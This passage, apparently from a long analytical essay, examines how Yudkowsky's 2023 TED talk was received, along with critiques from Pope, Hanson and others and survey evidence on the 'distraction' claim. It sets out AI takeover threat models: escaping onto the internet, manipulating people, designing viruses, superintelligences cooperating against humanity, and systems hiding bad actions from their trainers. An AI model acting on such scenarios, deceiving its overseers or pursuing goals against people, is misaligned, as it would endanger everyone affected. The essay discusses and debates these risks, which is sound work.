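The talk covered the three steps in between less fully. Podcast listeners had heard the evolution argument with its examples of condoms and ice cream, but Yudkowsky gave the TED audience only its conclusion, that pressing a thumbs-up button when things go well does not produce a mind that still wants good things once it is smarter than its trainers. He said he would explain why if he had more time, and told them to search for his "List of Lethalities", the long LessWrong post also known as "AGI Ruin". He left out the strawberry example and the claim it illustrated, that nobody can safely set a powerful AI even one narrow task. He also did not explain why an AI that was indifferent to people would kill them.

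Instead of going through these steps, he argued from the lack of a plan. He said people have endless hopeful ideas about how things might go well, and he could not have refuted them all even with 20 minutes and months to prepare. But he said no such hope had persuaded scientists in general, and nobody had a real engineering plan that he could criticize. This argument suits a six-minute talk because listeners can follow it without knowing any computer science. But it supports worry much better than near-certainty, because the chance of disaster without a plan depends on how dangerous the technology is.

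Yudkowsky made much the same distinction himself. He told the audience that they could worry without believing his exact predictions, as long as they believed the first serious attempt was unlikely to go well. He then gave his own, far darker forecast, which he had no time to defend. That forecast stuck with at least one person in the audience, Leberecht, who used it as the title of *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI* (2023).

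### Chris Anderson's questions

Questions took up nearly half of the ten and a half minutes that TED released. Anderson first asked how an AI could get out of the internet and command resources in the real world. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine sending the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century. People could build it from the drawings but would be surprised when cold air came out, because they would not know the law of nature it relies on.

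He offered some guesses anyway. An AI might be extraordinarily persuasive, or it might design a virus that gave people a cold and made them slightly easier to persuade. It might also build its own version of biology from materials stronger than proteins. He mentioned existing designs for artificial blood cells that would store oxygen in tiny sapphire vessels.

Anderson then asked why an AI without envy or anger would want to do any of this. Yudkowsky filled in one of the missing steps, arguing that almost any strange goal left over from training would lead an AI to do it if part of that goal could never be satisfied. An AI that only wanted more and more "tiny molecular squiggles" would keep needing more material. He said it could kill everyone as a side effect, to stop them from building a rival, or because it was using up the chemical energy on Earth.

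In the last question, Anderson said that some people in AI thought Yudkowsky could be "a very destructive figure", and asked whether any action would be justified to stop what Yudkowsky feared. Yudkowsky replied that stopping it would take governments and treaties. He said he had never proposed that individuals use violence, and that the "killer argument" against it was that it would not work. That is true, and he had given broader reasons in the TIME addenda. But to someone new to his views, this answer was less reassuring than a moral objection would have been.

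### How the room and the internet took it

The audience laughed several times, and many stood up at the end. LessWrong users who watched the recording disagreed about what the laughter meant. Some thought people were laughing from nerves, and one was reminded of Max Frisch's play *The Fire Raisers*, in which a man lets arsonists lodge in his house. Another pointed out that the laughs came where a TED speaker would normally place a joke, and that Yudkowsky, with so little time to rehearse, had not left pauses for them. Yudkowsky intended at least one of the laughs. When Anderson asked whether he really thought AIs would come up with something more devious, Yudkowsky asked, "Which part? That they're smarter than I am?" and made a face.

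The standing ovation was not automatic, as only a handful of people had stood for Brockman, according to Cool Hunting. But people can applaud a speaker's courage without accepting the forecast, and there is little evidence that the talk changed minds. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reported that most of the TED audience raised their hands that Tuesday when asked whether AI excited them, and most did so again when asked whether it scared them.

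Leberecht remembered "astonished faces" among 1,800 people, many of them firm optimists about technology. The next day, at a private dinner on AI, the host asked the roughly 150 guests who was "only concerned", and one person raised a hand. About half said they were "only excited". Leberecht turned to the one worrier and said, "now I'm only concerned, too." These answers do not suggest that Yudkowsky had won over the conference, although nobody had polled the same guests before the talk and a dinner about AI probably attracts enthusiasts.

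His proposal on data centres drew surprisingly little attention. Neither Leberecht nor the reporters from Axios, MediaPost and Cool Hunting mentioned that he was willing to risk a war, a point that had dominated the argument over the TIME article three weeks earlier.

The first people outside the hall to see the talk mostly watched the premature TEDx upload, which apparently came from a group in India. TEDx events are local events that others organize under TED's name, and viewers tend to expect less of them. Yudkowsky tweeted, "Looks like my Sudden Unexpected TED Talk got posted early," and bayesed copied the tweet into the LessWrong thread. One viewer there, misled by the label, thought it was perhaps the worst TEDx talk they had ever seen. TED officially released the talk in July with a question as its title, and its summary said that superintelligent AI "could probably kill us all", although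 Yudkowsky had said on stage that he expected everyone to die.

### The complaint about condescension

The most forceful criticism in the May thread came from an admirer who credited Yudkowsky with bringing them into the field and called him one of the smartest people alive. The admirer wrote that he was "not a good public speaker" and should either improve quickly or step aside. The admirer mainly feared that Yudkowsky's manner made people want to find reasons to disagree, and that they would find them.

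This critic objected mostly to Yudkowsky's condescension. Another LessWrong discussion that spring included an example, a tweet in which he listed ten "obvious" reasons why AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, beginning with the fact that nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity. One reader admired the list but disliked the word "obvious", which seemed to imply that anyone who disagreed was a moron. Someone else replied that calling the flaws in an argument obvious is not a personal insult, and that a reader so easily offended had probably already made up their mind.

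The TED talk weakens this complaint. The admirer conceded that, unlike every other appearance of his they had seen, it had not sounded condescending, and suggested that a short format with practice and coaching might have solved the problem. The short format probably helped, since it left him no time to spar with anyone. Nobody in the thread knew how much coaching TED had given him, and he had been told only on the Friday that he was needed. The complaint came back once he returned to long conversations. In a discussion after his 2025 book, someone who had heard him on Ezra Klein's podcast thought he had come unprepared and sounded defensive and incredulous.

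The long interviews of 2023 are poor evidence for or against the allies' fear of a backlash. One LessWrong user sensed "palpable repulsion" between Yudkowsky and both Lex Fridman and Dwarkesh Patel. But Patel conceded several points on air, and Fridman spent more than three hours looking for common ground.

### The effect of sounding certain

In the spring of 2023, a LessWrong user with a background in research on cognitive biases argued that overstated certainty lets listeners dismiss a claim by deciding that nobody could know that much. The user wrote that Yudkowsky might be right to say 99% under certain assumptions, but that an audience would not sit through them and would "just move on with their busy day, and assume he's crazy."

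Yudkowsky gave no percentage in his TED talk. A September 2025 *New York Times* profile, which Currier (2025) quotes in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. The profile gave the number a prominent place in a major newspaper, but the reporter also made a joke of it, adding "I didn't take it personally," and soon called Yudkowsky a kind of doomsday preacher.

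Near-certain predictions of doom can also hurt people who believe them. In *a dialogue with myself concerning eliezer yudkowsky*, posted on LessWrong soon after the TIME article, a former member of the community argues in three voices. One says that readers who engage with Yudkowsky's ideas are missing the despair underneath them. Another says the article will make people either laugh at Yudkowsky or start hoarding GPUs, and that he has never learned to persuade outsiders. The third points out that none of this is a counterargument, and the others shout it down. One commenter thanked the person who had posted the dialogue, because Yudkowsky's writings had left them paralysed by fear.

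Another commenter quoted a YouTube presenter who had studied his own viewing figures. About 90% of viewers typically stayed through the main part of a video, but that could fall to around 70% at the moment he used an emotionally charged word. This is one of the few numbers anyone brought to the argument, but it comes from a single political channel and measures whether viewers kept watching, not whether they were persuaded.

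Defenders replied that visible distress can make a speaker more believable. One viewer of the TED talk thought Yudkowsky resembled the familiar scientist who warns of disaster, whom nobody expects to be smooth, and that a more polished advocate would seem to want something. Leberecht's reaction supports this. To him, Yudkowsky "seemed to already be in a state of grief", while the people building AI sounded casual in their concern and none seemed especially trustworthy. But another LessWrong user, who thought the fear justified, found Yudkowsky close to hysterical and compared the talk to the scene in *Don't Look Up* where an astronomer shouts on television that everyone will die and loses the audience.

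### Squiggles and sapphire

Other allies objected to the words and examples. A viewer in the May thread wanted to retire "paperclip maximizer" and the newer "squiggle maximizer", insiders' names for an AI that pursues a pointless goal without limit, because they make the idea sound like a joke. The viewer also thought nanotechnology was too close to science fiction and preferred to talk about hacked nuclear facilities, runaway financial trading, engineered viruses and the blackmail of important people.

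The press reports partly bear this out. The sapphire vessels and the squiggles appear in none of the four accounts. Cool Hunting reported that Yudkowsky had warned of new biological and chemical weapons, and of AIs that manipulate governments with false information. Both dangers were already familiar, and he had not quite described either. But Choi had also used a strange example, the paperclip problem, on the same stage.

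The advice to be more realistic also has a drawback. A detailed, plausible scenario invites people to refute it, and once they have found a way to guard one nuclear plant, they may feel they have answered the whole argument. Several viewers wished Yudkowsky had given more concrete examples, though one of them admitted that people might then have got stuck on whether that particular story could happen. His refusal to predict the method is more honest, since he thinks a smarter opponent would surprise him, but it leaves newcomers with nothing to picture. When Anderson pressed him, he turned to his most exotic material.

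Simple comparisons seem to work better than either. In a later LessWrong discussion, one person described trying to explain the danger to their father, who concluded only that it is risky to give powerful tools to people with different values. A comparison to highway builders, who destroy an anthill in their path without hating the ants, helped. Some people who disliked the rest of the talk liked its chess comparison.

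### Clothes and company

The complaint about respectability became most pointed much later. In *Please Be Serious*, posted after the 2025 book and online by May 2026, a LessWrong user begged Yudkowsky to stop making public appearances and stick to writing. Yudkowsky had just accepted $10,000 to appear on the podcast Doom Debates against an anonymous man billed as the director of an AI lab, who interrupted, yelled and swore. Yudkowsky wore a steampunk costume, and a newspaper article had already run a picture of him in a sparkly hat. The user argued that respected people protect their reputations by being choosy about whom they debate, and that eccentricity is riskier for a man without a high-school diploma than for most people.

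The post's only data came from a Reddit poll on whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously. On a forum for followers of Sam Harris, 300 of 571 respondents (53%) answered no. A defender thought it a good achievement to be taken seriously by nearly half of them, given how alarming his conclusion is. The critic replied that people can take someone seriously while disagreeing, so the poll did measure credibility. That is fair, but the respondents had chosen to take part and were judging his whole public record, so the poll cannot show how wearing a hat affected his credibility.

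Other replies were better. One compared Yudkowsky to Richard Stallman, the eccentric founder of the free software movement, which also had spokesmen in suits. It argued that a cause can use both because they attract different people. Another noted that the debate had only about 17,000 views on YouTube. That is roughly a hundredth as many as Yudkowsky's interview with Fridman, so the debate probably had little effect on his reputation. A third said that founding a well-known nonprofit and writing a well-known book are rarer credentials than a degree.

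According to the post, Yudkowsky had said he might change how he dressed if it ever looked like a matter of life and death, though he would more likely withdraw from public view. This is an odd answer, because he thinks everyone's life is already at stake. It makes sense only if he thinks his clothes make no difference to the outcome, which his critics dispute.

### The lesson from climate politics

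These complaints reflected a fear that people would polarize into camps for and against worrying about AI, whatever party they voted for. The user who had warned against overstated certainty compared this to climate change, arguing that half the public had become more sceptical even as the evidence and the experts converged, because people saw their friends taking sides and found it easier and more rewarding to notice arguments that fitted their friends' views. In 2023 few people had strong views on AI, so advocates still had a chance to avoid the same result if they showed respect and gave people time to think.

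The writer had tried this on a friend who had worked at DeepMind. The first conversation went badly. In the second, the writer listened more, and they found they mainly disagreed about timing. The friend thought dangerous AI was about 30 years away, if it ever came, and that solutions would become clearer as it got closer.

Commenters found two problems with the climate comparison. First, fossil-fuel companies paid for doubt about climate science, so the scientists' tone may have mattered much less than the money. Second, some climate researchers damaged trust by refusing to admit errors in case sceptics used them, which is a warning against managing one's image too carefully. By that reasoning, MIRI's habit of saying exactly what it believes looks like an advantage.

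Even if polarization is a real danger, blaming Yudkowsky for it would require evidence that he caused more of it than others did. In the May thread, a sceptic asked for a comparison with other speakers, and thought Yudkowsky was rather good at avoiding polarizing statements, while Hinton made plainly political remarks. Someone replied that angry-sounding commentators kept quoting Yudkowsky but did not quote Hinton that way. That would also be expected if Yudkowsky was the loudest voice, as the person replying partly conceded. Nobody compared how similar listeners reacted to the two men making the same point.

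Nearly all the evidence on both sides of this dispute is anecdote of this kind. Critics reported that they and their friends were irritated, while defenders reported an ovation and their own sympathy. A few researchers had begun to test messages about AI risk in surveys, but hardly anyone arguing about Yudkowsky's manner mentioned those surveys.

### Crying wolf

The disagreement about timing raised another worry, which would apply however persuasive the speaker was. In mid-2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the warnings had been "too successful too soon". Colleagues from outside the field seemed to have gathered that catastrophe might be only years away. The writer thought AI capable of killing everyone was more likely over ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30.

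If that is right, by 2028 the public would have seen the benefits of AI and some real harms, such as those AI ethics researchers study, but nothing close to extinction. The writer feared that people would remember 2023 with embarrassment, as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that warned of economic and environmental collapse. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue would be reluctant to do so again, just as the danger was becoming acute. The argument holds even if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, as long as it arrives later than he expects.

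The writer did not think the campaign had been a mistake, since the work might need decades of preparation. The writer advised saying clearly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, cooperating with AI ethics researchers on matters such as outside evaluation and legal liability, and not celebrating winning a debate that could be lost again within five years.

Several readers doubted that 2028 would look like that. One argued that even if catastrophe was 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 and people would expect more, so they would be unlikely to think the warnings had been silly. The writer called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader thought that impressive systems would instead reassure people if they did no visible harm. The public would conclude that the worriers had tried to hold back something wonderful, and would be proved wrong too late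 for it to matter.

A year after the talk, the absence of a catastrophe was already being counted against Yudkowsky. In April 2024 Marcus (2024), who had shared the stage with him, reviewed the previous year's talks in *TED, AI, and the test of time*. Yudkowsky had warned that AI would kill everyone, he wrote, and "I am happy to report that so far it hasn't." Marcus added that this did not guarantee safety in the future, but he saw no sign that the danger had come any closer in a year. This was unfair to the talk, in which Yudkowsky had said that nobody could calculate when it would happen. But listeners were inclined to assume a date, and Axios had summarized the same talk as a warning about the "imminent arrival" of superhuman machines.

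Marcus's verdict looks worse now, given the rogue AI incidents of 2026 and the industry's own calls for a possible slowdown. Readers who expected AI to keep looking powerful have been right so far, and alarm about it has grown since 2023. Part of the worry did come true, as the Senate seems to have lost interest between Schumer's forum in 2023 and Sanders's complaint in 2026, even though no prophecy had failed.

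The year the writer named, 2028, has not arrived, and nobody can say before 2033 whether catastrophe was more than ten years away in 2023. The worriers now risk losing credibility for a slightly different reason than the writer expected, which is that engineers have contained the incidents AI has caused. If that continues for several more years, many people will reasonably conclude that the problem is manageable, and Yudkowsky's claim that weak systems teach little about strong ones will become less persuasive with each incident.

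## The complaint that the message itself was wrong

Most of the allies who were uncomfortable with Yudkowsky's manner thought he was right, or nearly right, about the danger. Other critics thought his forecast was false, a problem that better delivery could not have fixed. Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson knew the argument well and rejected its certainty. Technology optimists expected the prediction to fail, as earlier predictions of doom had. AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse, thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from those harms and flattered the companies responsible for them.

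### Pope's objections to the Bankless episode

Pope is an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%. He had noticed that optimists rarely addressed Yudkowsky's specific arguments, so in March 2023 he went through the Bankless interview claim by claim in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He mainly disputed the comparison with human evolution, Yudkowsky's chief evidence that training does not give an AI the goal its makers train it for.

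In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) divided every learning system into three levels. In a person, the genome sets up the learning process, the connections between brain cells store what the person learns, and the firing of those cells applies it. The matching parts of an AI are its training code, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activity while it runs. Natural selection acts on the genome and has almost no direct influence on what a person learns, whereas gradient descent changes the weights, which hold an AI's knowledge and habits. Pope added that the animals of one generation together take billions of learning steps, and that this learning is lost when they die.

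Yudkowsky treats prehistoric life as humanity's training and modern life as the test that humanity failed. Pope replied that a modern person is a new learner who grew up with different experiences. Two learners with different upbringings will usually differ more than one learner does in two settings, so the comparison makes training look less dependable than it is. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them want it. Pope likened natural selection's task to landing a plane at a chosen airport when you can only alter the shape of the fuselage at take-off. An AI that learns from human writing, however, picks up a concept of what people value.

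He had a similar answer to the ice cream example. People like ice cream because eating it sets off reward circuits that natural selection had already built, and they go back for more. He thought developers should therefore avoid rewarding bad actions. He admitted that this is hard, because developers often use a reward system that was itself trained, and do not know exactly what it favours. That admission weakens his answer considerably. Developers have to notice a bad action to withhold the reward, and Yudkowsky fears systems clever enough to hide it.

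Yudkowsky had also asked listeners to picture all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human being in one tiny corner. Pope called the picture extremely misleading. Real data with many dimensions hardly ever fill the space evenly. They bunch into thin strands, and he expected the same of the minds that people can build. He cited a training technique that confines a network with some 30 million adjustable numbers to 40 dimensions or fewer. Engineers looking only for what worked best on language had also arrived at something like the brain's recipe, mostly prediction with a little reward, and they apply it to text that people wrote. The AIs that companies are likely to build should therefore be much closer to the human corner than a randomly chosen mind would be. Yudkowsky's answer to Patel, that an actor does not become the character he plays, applies here too, because a system can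 think about human things in a human way and still have different goals.

On the strawberry, Pope pointed out that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying one. Training instils a tendency roughly in proportion to the examples available, and there are many examples of people being helpful or decent but none of people copying strawberries cell by cell. He would train an AI on broad aims such as helpfulness and decency, then direct it to copy the strawberry.

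Pope was also baffled by Yudkowsky's remark that a mistaken rocket engineer does not usually get twice the height on half the fuel. He compared Yudkowsky instead to an onlooker who predicts that the rocket will fail. If the onlooker is wrong about how rockets work, a successful launch becomes more likely. Pope did not accept that experience always makes a field more pessimistic, either. Veteran theorists had wrongly expected very large neural networks to memorize their training data and learn nothing general. Yudkowsky had once assumed, in an argument with Christiano, that a method for generating images called a generative adversarial network could not have worked on the first try, but its inventor, Ian Goodfellow, had got one working in under a day.

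These objections weaken Yudkowsky's 99% estimate more than they weaken the general worry about AI. Someone who puts the danger at 10% can give up the evolution argument and still be uneasy, because nobody has shown that training works on a system smarter than its trainers. Near-certainty requires evidence that training will fail, and evolution was the best evidence Yudkowsky had offered. Pope's own optimism depended heavily on the chatbots of 2023 and on his expectation that the methods used to control them would keep working.

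### How Yudkowsky and others answered Pope

Yudkowsky first commented that the post was "kinda long" and asked Pope for its strongest point. This annoyed several readers, and one called it ironic that Yudkowsky, of all people, was complaining about length. Yudkowsky then wrote that he was surprised anyone would choose to engage with an unrehearsed podcast for a lay audience, and that critics should pick an item from "AGI Ruin". Pope answered that he had done so seven months earlier, in a post on the item that relies on evolution. That post had drawn less than 5% as many comments as the new one drew in a day.

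The complaint about the podcast was reasonable from a researcher's point of view but not from a listener's. Another reader pointed out that Bankless had not mentioned "AGI Ruin". Its audience therefore knew only the simplified argument and could benefit from a critique of that version.

Pope said his strongest point was that today's AIs do improve themselves, because training makes them better at further learning. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him, and that he had only meant GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody runs it. Pope added the correction to his post but argued that it did not help Yudkowsky's case. Developers could let a model keep learning as people used it, he wrote, but this would cost more and let users feed it bad data. The exchange cleared up a side issue, but Yudkowsky did not respond there about evolution, the subject on which Pope had said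 he would be most interested in an answer.

Others defended the analogy. One pointed to an old essay about raising children, in which Yudkowsky argues that a child can absorb its parents' values only because it is born with a strategy for learning values from its surroundings. By this reasoning, a machine without that strategy would not absorb values from a kind upbringing. Pope could reply that an AI acquires a similar strategy by learning from human text, so the two sides disagreed about what a network learns.

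Someone also pointed out that prehistoric people could have made something sweeter and fattier than ice cream. Ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat, while an even mixture of honey and animal fat is about 41% sugar and 50% fat. The person who answered conceded the point but thought it made the ice cream analogy more meaningful, because people ended up loving a food for properties such as being cold, which nobody could have predicted from what natural selection rewarded. This argument is better than the original, but its defender admitted that it is harder to explain to a general audience.

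The argument has since moved to a comparison with selective breeding. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to the 2025 book, starts from the idea that training a model for a task is less like natural selection than the book suggests. Christiano had made a similar point. He thought that people carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay that way across the normal range of human behaviour, and that the method might break down only far beyond present human abilities.

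A member of MIRI's staff replied with an analogy to tigers, which are bright orange because their prey cannot tell orange from green. Hunting selected for tigers that were hidden from deer, which left their colour free to vary in ways any human would notice. The staff member argued that developers likewise select AIs for the qualities they know how to test, while other qualities change unnoticed. Even dog breeders, who start with a familiar animal, produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe.

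A critic who agreed that the danger was terrifying still found this misleading. There may be countless strange systems that would pass a developer's tests, but neural networks strongly favour simple solutions, so the number of strange ones proves little. The critic thought the real question was whether developers know which training examples will produce the behaviour they want. The MIRI employee thought developers plainly did not, and that the burden of proof was on them.

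People still complained about Yudkowsky's fondness for analogies after the book came out. According to Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the book relies on vague theory and long parables where readers would expect evidence. All three have a stake in the question, since critics tell them that their work will destroy the world.

### Robin Hanson's second opinion

The Bankless hosts found the February interview troubling and wanted another interpretation. In mid-April they released *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), a 100-minute interview with Hanson, a George Mason University economist who had been debating Yudkowsky on the subject for more than a decade. Adams said on air that Hanson had not had a chance to hear the earlier episode, so Hanson was responding to the position he knew from those debates.

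Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as a series of many assumptions. An ordinary AI, one among many, is given the task of improving itself. It finds a method that works far better than anything the rest of the world has, helps with nearly every kind of task, and keeps working through perhaps ten orders of magnitude. Its owners do not notice. Along the way it turns from a tool into an agent with its own plans, its goals change almost completely, and it ends up with no use for people except for their atoms. Hanson said that most inventions bring small gains in a narrow area, and that those gains run out. He thought each assumption was somewhat unlikely and all of them together very unlikely.

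He gave no numbers. As an illustration, if a scenario needs seven things to happen, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all seven is 0.7 to the seventh power, or about 8%. At 95% each, it is about 70%. The steps also make one another more likely. Hanson himself said that very fast improvement would make it more plausible that the owners failed to notice. And if other scenarios lead to the same outcome, the improbability of this one is less reassuring. Hanson (2023) repeated the case in writing in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, and a reader objected that many people who worry about AI have slow scenarios in mind, with no sudden leap.

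Hanson thought owners would have good reason to watch the few AIs that could become dangerous. A system that plans taxi routes, however brilliant, is unlikely to start planning its own future. Anyone who deliberately built a general agent would know it and test it accordingly. He also thought companies would make AIs to fill jobs that people do now, such as lawyer or housekeeper, and that these AIs would have to be fairly humanlike to fit those roles.

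Hanson was far less reassuring about the long run. People have abandoned much of what their ancestors held most dear, including their religions and clan loyalties, and he expected our descendants, artificial or otherwise, to abandon much of what we value. Technology might squeeze a million years of such change into a century. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson (2023) argued that much of the alarm about AI is really alarm about this kind of change. A reader disagreed, saying that people like Yudkowsky generally welcome new technology and fear AI because humans wiped out many less intelligent species.

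On Hanson's account, the two futures differed in speed, the number of AIs, how far their values drift, and whether they respect property. He expected millions or billions of AIs, which would need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Humans might lose their jobs to them and live on savings, as retired people do. He told Bankless that workers could kill retirees and take their money, but they don't, because everyone would then wonder who was next. A single all-powerful AI would not have that reason to hold back.

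This is the most original reply to Yudkowsky that a large audience heard that spring, but workers also spare the retired because they love some of them and expect to be old themselves. An AI would never expect to become human. Institutions can also protect their members while leaving outsiders unprotected. European states mostly respected one another's property while they seized land from people in the Americas and Africa. Yudkowsky had anticipated the point in "AGI Ruin", writing that twenty superintelligences with different goals would most naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

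Hanson also saw risks for humans. He reminded the hosts that horse numbers fell sharply because of cars, then recovered as people kept horses as pets. He thought a war between humans and robots was far more likely than a takeover by a single AI. The hosts summed up his view as one in which humans might become pets but would not all die. Even so, he worried more about regulation of AI than about AI itself.

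### The comparison with Paul Ehrlich

Within days of the TIME article, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past scares, published *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). It opens with a forecast that the end will come "sometime in the next 15 years", which sounds like Yudkowsky but came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. The population has since risen from about three and a half billion to more than eight billion, but the famines he predicted never came, because farming improved faster than the population grew.

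Ehrlich and Yudkowsky both told the general public that a catastrophe was all but settled, and both thought the emergency justified coercion. The newsletter linked Ehrlich's ideas to forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. This somewhat overstates his influence, as India had run a national family-planning programme since 1952, but the newsletter was right to warn that a false alarm can itself harm people. It also argued that slowing AI would kill people whom AI-discovered drugs might have saved. Yudkowsky would have liked an exemption for biology, which partly answers that objection.

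The newsletter also asked what date would prove Yudkowsky wrong. Ehrlich still insisted at 90 that he had only got the timing wrong. Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asked how many years the world has to go without ending before one concludes that "maybe it didn't end because that reason was wrong". The newsletter expected Yudkowsky never to give a date.

On Bankless, Yudkowsky gave an outer limit of 50 years, so if no catastrophe has happened by 2073, he will have been wrong about timing. The newsletter also quoted him as saying that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. They will start around 2028, but their survival will not refute him, because he gave them a fair chance of living. Critics often attribute a firmer date to him than he gave. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes the 2025 book, together with a forecast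 called "AI 2027", as predicting near-certain destruction or obsolescence within ten years.

Setting a date would test only the forecast, not the underlying claim about what a superhuman AI would do if someone built one. Ehrlich's claim concerned a trend already under way, so each good harvest counted against it, but years in which nobody builds a superhuman AI are no evidence either way. Critics may fairly object that this makes the claim much harder to refute than Ehrlich's, but that does not make it false.

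Past false alarms are weaker evidence against the AI warnings than they seem. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. But any list of past predictions of human extinction will contain only failures, because nobody would be alive to write it if one had come true. Predictions of smaller disasters have a mixed record. One of CSIS's examples is a 2019 forecast of how many people the next pandemic would kill. Even if the number was too high, a pandemic began within months and killed millions.

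Confident, well-informed people have often overestimated how sure they can be, so a listener who cannot judge the technical argument is right to discount a 99% estimate of doom. Yudkowsky's own record is another reason to discount his. One critic, responding to "Death With Dignity", reviewed that record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* and found that Yudkowsky's older beliefs had turned out wrong, while the unresolved ones looked overconfident in hindsight.

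Ehrlich's predictions failed because he underrated trial and error. Plant breeders and farmers tried new seeds and methods, kept what worked, and spread it. If early AI disasters are small enough to learn from, engineers may do the same, and the comparison with Ehrlich will look apt. Yudkowsky says there will be no second try, and Ehrlich's mistakes about wheat don't show whether that is true.

The newsletter also made the familiar objection that chess is far simpler than the real world. A reader replied that this explains why superhuman chess came first, and asked for evidence that messier tasks were impossible rather than just slower to master. The reader had the stronger argument, as the Olympiad results of 2025 suggest.

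### The charges of distraction and flattery

Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*, written in October 2023, described the public debate as a battle between factions, some alarmed by distant dangers that sound like science fiction, some by what chatbots and deepfakes were already doing, and some motivated by revenue. The first two groups had been arguing since before 2023, but the pause letter, which eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, intensified the dispute.

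*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collected the complaints of AI ethics researchers. They said that the AI safety field assigned probabilities to catastrophe without evidence, took money and students from work on existing harms, and helped companies recruit. Some saw a class interest in it, since the well-off are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everybody does. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, drew the same contrast in an interview that Belshaw quotes with approval in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that marginalized people are being hurt now, while the doom story is about what might happen to the powerful.

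Journalists added that the AI companies liked the doom story. Wong (2023), in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, an Atlantic article that also ran as "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", called the signatories of the one-sentence statement "merchants of artificial intelligence" warning of the power of their own products. He noted that their executives had spent the preceding weeks touring capitals and asking for limited regulation. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2023) made the argument in its headline. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* blamed the press and argued that the panic was more out of control than the AI.

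The charge of flattery fits the executives better than it fits Yudkowsky. A company may profit if people believe its product is powerful enough to need careful handling, but not if governments shut down its computers, as he asked them to do in TIME. The statement that Wong found suspicious contained no such request.

The charge is partly right, because a warning can help a company whatever the speaker intends. Investors can notice the word "powerful" and ignore the words "shut it down", as MIRI had long feared. But who gains from a claim has no bearing on whether it is true. Wong himself seemed less sure by August 2025, when *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) described the voices of doom as more panicked "and harder to dismiss".

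Bristow and colleagues thought that the root of the quarrel was a disagreement about probability. People in the AI safety field expect that somebody will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while AI ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. If the ethics researchers are right, nearly any attention to extinction is a waste, but if they are wrong, concentrating on biased hiring software looks, in the AI safety field's favourite image, like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. The two groups also differ in values, since the AI safety field counts everybody equally, including future people, and the ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now.

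A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that a danger need not be likely to deserve discussion if it is big enough. That is a persuasive defence of discussing extinction, but it does not justify telling the public that extinction is nearly certain. Many people who worry about AI would support the discussion and still reject that message.

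Both sides still want much of the same regulation, and neither trusts the companies to take responsibility seriously. The distraction charge is also partly a testable claim about psychology, that people who worry about extinction will worry less about bias or lost jobs.

### Testing the distraction claim

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first was on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

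Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the comparison. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

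The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted P-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, corrected for the many tests the researchers ran. By convention, researchers treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
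| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
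| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably make people less worried about immediate harms, and in the first study they made people slightly more worried about those too. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

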